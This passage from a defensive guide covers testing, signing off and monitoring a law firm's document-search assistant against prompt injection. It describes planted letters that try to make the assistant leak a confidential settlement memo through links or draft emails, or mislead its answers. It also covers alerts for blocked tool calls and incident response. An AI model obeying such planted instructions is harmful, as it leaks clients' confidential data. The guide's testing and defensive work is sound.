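Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's output. Again, the article does not specify what level is appropriate. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for systems in the categories listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in August 2030. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks all the changes on the original text.

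The example assistant probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it is used by one side's lawyers. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research facts and law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. That could change if the firm used the assistant in arbitrations that its partners decide, or to assess job applicants. The Act would apply to a British firm only if it had some connection with the EU, such as an office there or clients there who use the assistant's output.

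Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives European standards bodies time to write detailed standards. Once the EU lists those standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The standards could in principle contain numerical limits, but the firm can't wait for them.

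#### Setting the firm's own limits

The firm therefore has to choose its own limits, and should do so before it sees the results. For leaks through outside links, it could require that every attempt by the script that always tries to leak fails, because ordinary software should be able to block them all. It can't expect the same of misleading answers, so it might set a limit of 5%.

The limit is ambiguous unless the firm specifies whether it applies to the measured rate or to the top of the confidence interval. Suppose that planted text makes 8 of 200 answers materially wrong. The measured rate is 4%, which is below the limit, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%, so the assistant would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The second rule is safer and gives the firm a reason to run more tests, since a larger sample narrows the interval.

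### Deciding what to do about the remaining risk

Suppose the tester puts 100 planted letters through the whole system, asks three questions about each, and finds no leak of the settlement memo. The 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is then about 3% of letters. To turn this into a yearly risk, the risk owner needs to know how many hostile letters will arrive each year, which testing can't establish. At the upper limit, the yearly chance of a leak is about 3% with one hostile letter and about 46% (1 − 0.97^20) with 20. The true chance could be close to zero in both cases.

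The true figure could be higher than even 46%, because a real letter might come up in far more than three questions and a skilled attacker won't choose one at random. The report should give the risk owner the range and the assumptions behind it, because a single figure from the middle would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

She should then consider the worst credible harm. In the example, the client would accept £417,350. If the firm hopes to settle for £600,000, a leak could cost the client up to £182,650, and the firm could lose the client. A single letter releasing all 200,000 documents is much less credible, because each answer draws on only a handful of passages. However, the same letter could leak a little more each time it was retrieved, so the harm could spread across the whole case.

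Multiplying the likelihood by the harm gives an expected loss between almost nothing and £84,000 a year, a range too wide to help much with the decision. It is more useful to ask which part of the risk the firm can remove and what that would cost.

The firm could restrict the corpus by removing settlement memos from the index. If 300 of the 200,000 documents are settlement memos, this removes only 0.15% of the corpus, but the lawyers would have to open those memos themselves. The same figures may still appear in emails and meeting notes, so the firm would also have to search for copies.

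Removing outside links and the email tool would leave far fewer ways for a planted instruction to send anything out. The lawyers would lose the drafting feature, which some may value more than the search.

The firm could have a lawyer approve each draft before it is sent. In the earlier exercise, lawyers caught 14 of 20 altered drafts, but their true miss rate could be as high as 54%. At that rate, approval would cut the 46% figure to about 28% if every leak went by email. That would help, but not enough to justify relying on approval alone. Where an organisation counts human oversight as a control, ETSI requires technical measures to support it. For example, the firm could highlight any recipient who doesn't appear in the case record.

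Accepting the risk is reasonable when the harm is limited and somebody is likely to notice it. For example, the risk of a misleading summary may be acceptable if the assistant shows the original passages beside it and the lawyer has to check them before relying on a date or a sum.

David C advises that a language model may not suit a use that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The firm could decide against deployment for such uses without rejecting the whole assistant. It might allow questions about published judgments and old closed cases but refuse to let the assistant read a live settlement file alongside the other side's letters.

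Refusing also carries risk. Lawyers who can't use the firm's assistant may paste documents into a public chatbot, where the firm has no entitlement check and no logs. The risk owner should compare the assistant with what people will do without it. This is a reason to offer a limited assistant promptly, but only a weak reason to accept a risk that the firm could remove by leaving out 300 memos.

### A model sign-off statement

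Suppose the risk owner decides to take the settlement memos out of the index, block outside links and require approval of every email. The tester repeats the 300 trials on the changed assistant, using other restricted documents as targets, and again finds no leak. The two of them could then sign something like this:

> *Tester's statement.* From 2 to 27 November 2026, we tested release 3.2 of the assistant with the model, instructions, settings and index listed in Annex A. Annex B lists every run, our hours and our experience. In the final round we planted 100 letters and asked three questions about each. None of the 300 trials leaked restricted content through a link, an image or a draft email. The 95% upper limit on the share of such letters that would cause a leak is about 3%. In a separate test, planted text made 8 of 200 answers materially wrong (4%, with an interval of 2% to 8%). We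 did not test handwritten documents or letters in languages other than English and French. These results do not show that the assistant is secure against prompt injection. *Risk owner's statement.* I have read the report and discussed it with the tester. For the firm, I accept the risk that planted text will mislead an answer, provided that the assistant shows its sources. I accept the remaining risk of a leak through a draft email, provided that a lawyer approves each one. Settlement memos must stay out of the index, and outside links must stay off. My acceptance ends on 30 November 2027, or as soon as any event in Annex C occurs.

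The statement contains no overall verdict such as "pass", because the risk owner has accepted some harms and refused others. If she later wants the settlement memos back in the index, she has to make a new decision.

### When the sign-off ends

A signature with no end date will eventually cover a version of the system that nobody has tested. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. For the example assistant, Annex C could list the updates that count as major.

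| Event | What to do before signing again |
|---|---|
| The supplier or the firm changes the model | Run the whole fixed set and a short adaptive search |
| The assistant starts to read a new source | Update the threat model, then plant documents in that source and test parsing and retrieval |
| The assistant gains a tool or another exit route | Run the script that always tries to leak, then repeat the adaptive and human tests |
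| Somebody publishes a new class of attack | Add cases for it to the fixed set and run them on the current version |
| The fixed date arrives | Repeat the full plan, with fresh attacks |

The sign-off ends when the assistant is connected to a new source, because a new source brings in writers and file formats that the test didn't cover. New documents from an existing source don't end it, since they arrive every day. Connecting the assistant to a shared folder that clients can write to, for instance, could change the risk more than adding 10,000 letters of the kind it already reads.

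Model changes are harder to notice when the model runs on the supplier's computers, so the firm should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of its replacement. ETSI recommends that developers help their customers with model changes, for example by offering previews and separate versions of the interface. The firm should also log changes to its own instructions and settings, since editing one sentence in the developer instructions may alter how the model treats retrieved text.

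"A new class of attack" needs a definition, because otherwise any blog post about an attack could trigger a retest. A sensible rule is to count an attack as new if it uses an entry point, an exit route or a way past a safeguard that no existing case covers. Under that rule, a letter with new wording isn't a new attack, but the CoSnitch attack, which left instructions in an assistant's memory, would have been new for a firm that had never tested memory. Somebody at the firm has to be responsible for watching for new attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) sets out a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks, open for comment until 18 December. It is a good list for checking the fixed set once a year, but the firm also needs suppliers' advisories and researchers' disclosures, which appear much sooner.

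The firm should decide in advance what happens when the sign-off lapses. Lawyers will resist losing the assistant overnight, and a rule everyone ignores is worse than no rule. One workable default is to let the assistant keep answering questions but disable its email tool until somebody signs again. Urgent security patches need an exception, because delaying one for a three-week test could leave a known vulnerability open. The firm can install the patch, run the fixed set of tests the same day and complete the rest afterwards.

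### Watching the assistant after release

Testing covers a few weeks of attacks that the firm invented, so monitoring is its best chance of noticing other attacks. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) describes another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, as a response to the limits of one-off audits for AI systems that change. ETSI designed it to support continuous evidence collection and automated reporting. A single law firm is unlikely to need the full framework, but it can collect some evidence every day.

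#### Logs and alerts

ETSI requires the organisation running an AI system to log system and user actions, and recommends analysing those logs for anomalies and security breaches. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, perhaps including the model's full input and output and its tool use. Because full logs of the live system would expose confidential papers, the law firm can instead record the user, the time, the document and passage numbers, every attempted tool call and every blocked link. If the index keeps old versions of its passages, an investigator can rebuild most of the context from the document and passage numbers.

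A few events are unusual enough to justify an immediate alert:

- The assistant tries to add a recipient whom the lawyer didn't name.
- An answer contains an outside link that the interface has to remove.
- A restricted passage reaches the context of a user without an entitlement to it.
- A canary string from an invented memo in the live corpus appears in an answer or a draft.

A blocked action deserves attention even though nothing leaked, because it may mean that the model has obeyed a planted instruction. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack early. Monitoring failed calls works less well against an opposing solicitor who has practised on another system and sends a single letter that works the first time, because the firm would have no failed attempts to find.

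Lawyers can notice things that software can't, such as an answer that has become oddly vague about one case. ETSI requires organisations to tell users about threats that developers can't resolve, and to give them guidance on a system's limitations and likely failures. For the example assistant, a single page may be enough. It could include instructions to check dates and sums against the source and to report any unexpected link or recipient, along with the name of the person to call.

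#### Responding to an incident

ETSI also requires the organisation to have a plan for managing AI incidents and another for recovery, and to test both. The law firm's first step is to switch off the exit routes, which one person on duty should be able to do without a meeting. The next is to preserve the logs before any automatic deletion. Somebody should remove every trace of the planted document only after that, as they would after a test.

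The firm then has to find out who saw what. Suppose it discovers that a letter it received six weeks ago contained a planted instruction. If the log records document numbers, a search might show that the letter was in the context for 37 answers and that three of those contexts also held a confidential memo. The firm can examine those three answers for leaks and have the lawyers recheck the other 34 for misleading advice. Without document numbers, it would have to treat every answer about the case since the letter arrived as suspect.

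If personal data has leaked, the UK GDPR generally gives the firm 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm may also have to tell the client, and quickly if a negotiation is under way. A rehearsal on the synthetic copy would show whether staff need an afternoon or a fortnight to reconstruct the 37 answers. ETSI recommends being able to restore a known good state, so the rehearsal should include rebuilding the index without the planted letter.

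#### Regression tests

The firm should rerun the fixed test set after each change, and also once a month in case the supplier has changed something without announcing it. Any new leak should stop the release until somebody has explained it. The firm should also investigate any sudden improvement, because it may only mean that the indexing job has broken.

After an incident, the tester should add the real letter to the test set, replacing the client's names and figures with invented ones. The firm should repair the assistant, confirm that the letter no longer works, and try several variations in case the repair stops only that wording. The risk owner then has to sign again, because the real attack has given her better evidence about the likelihood.
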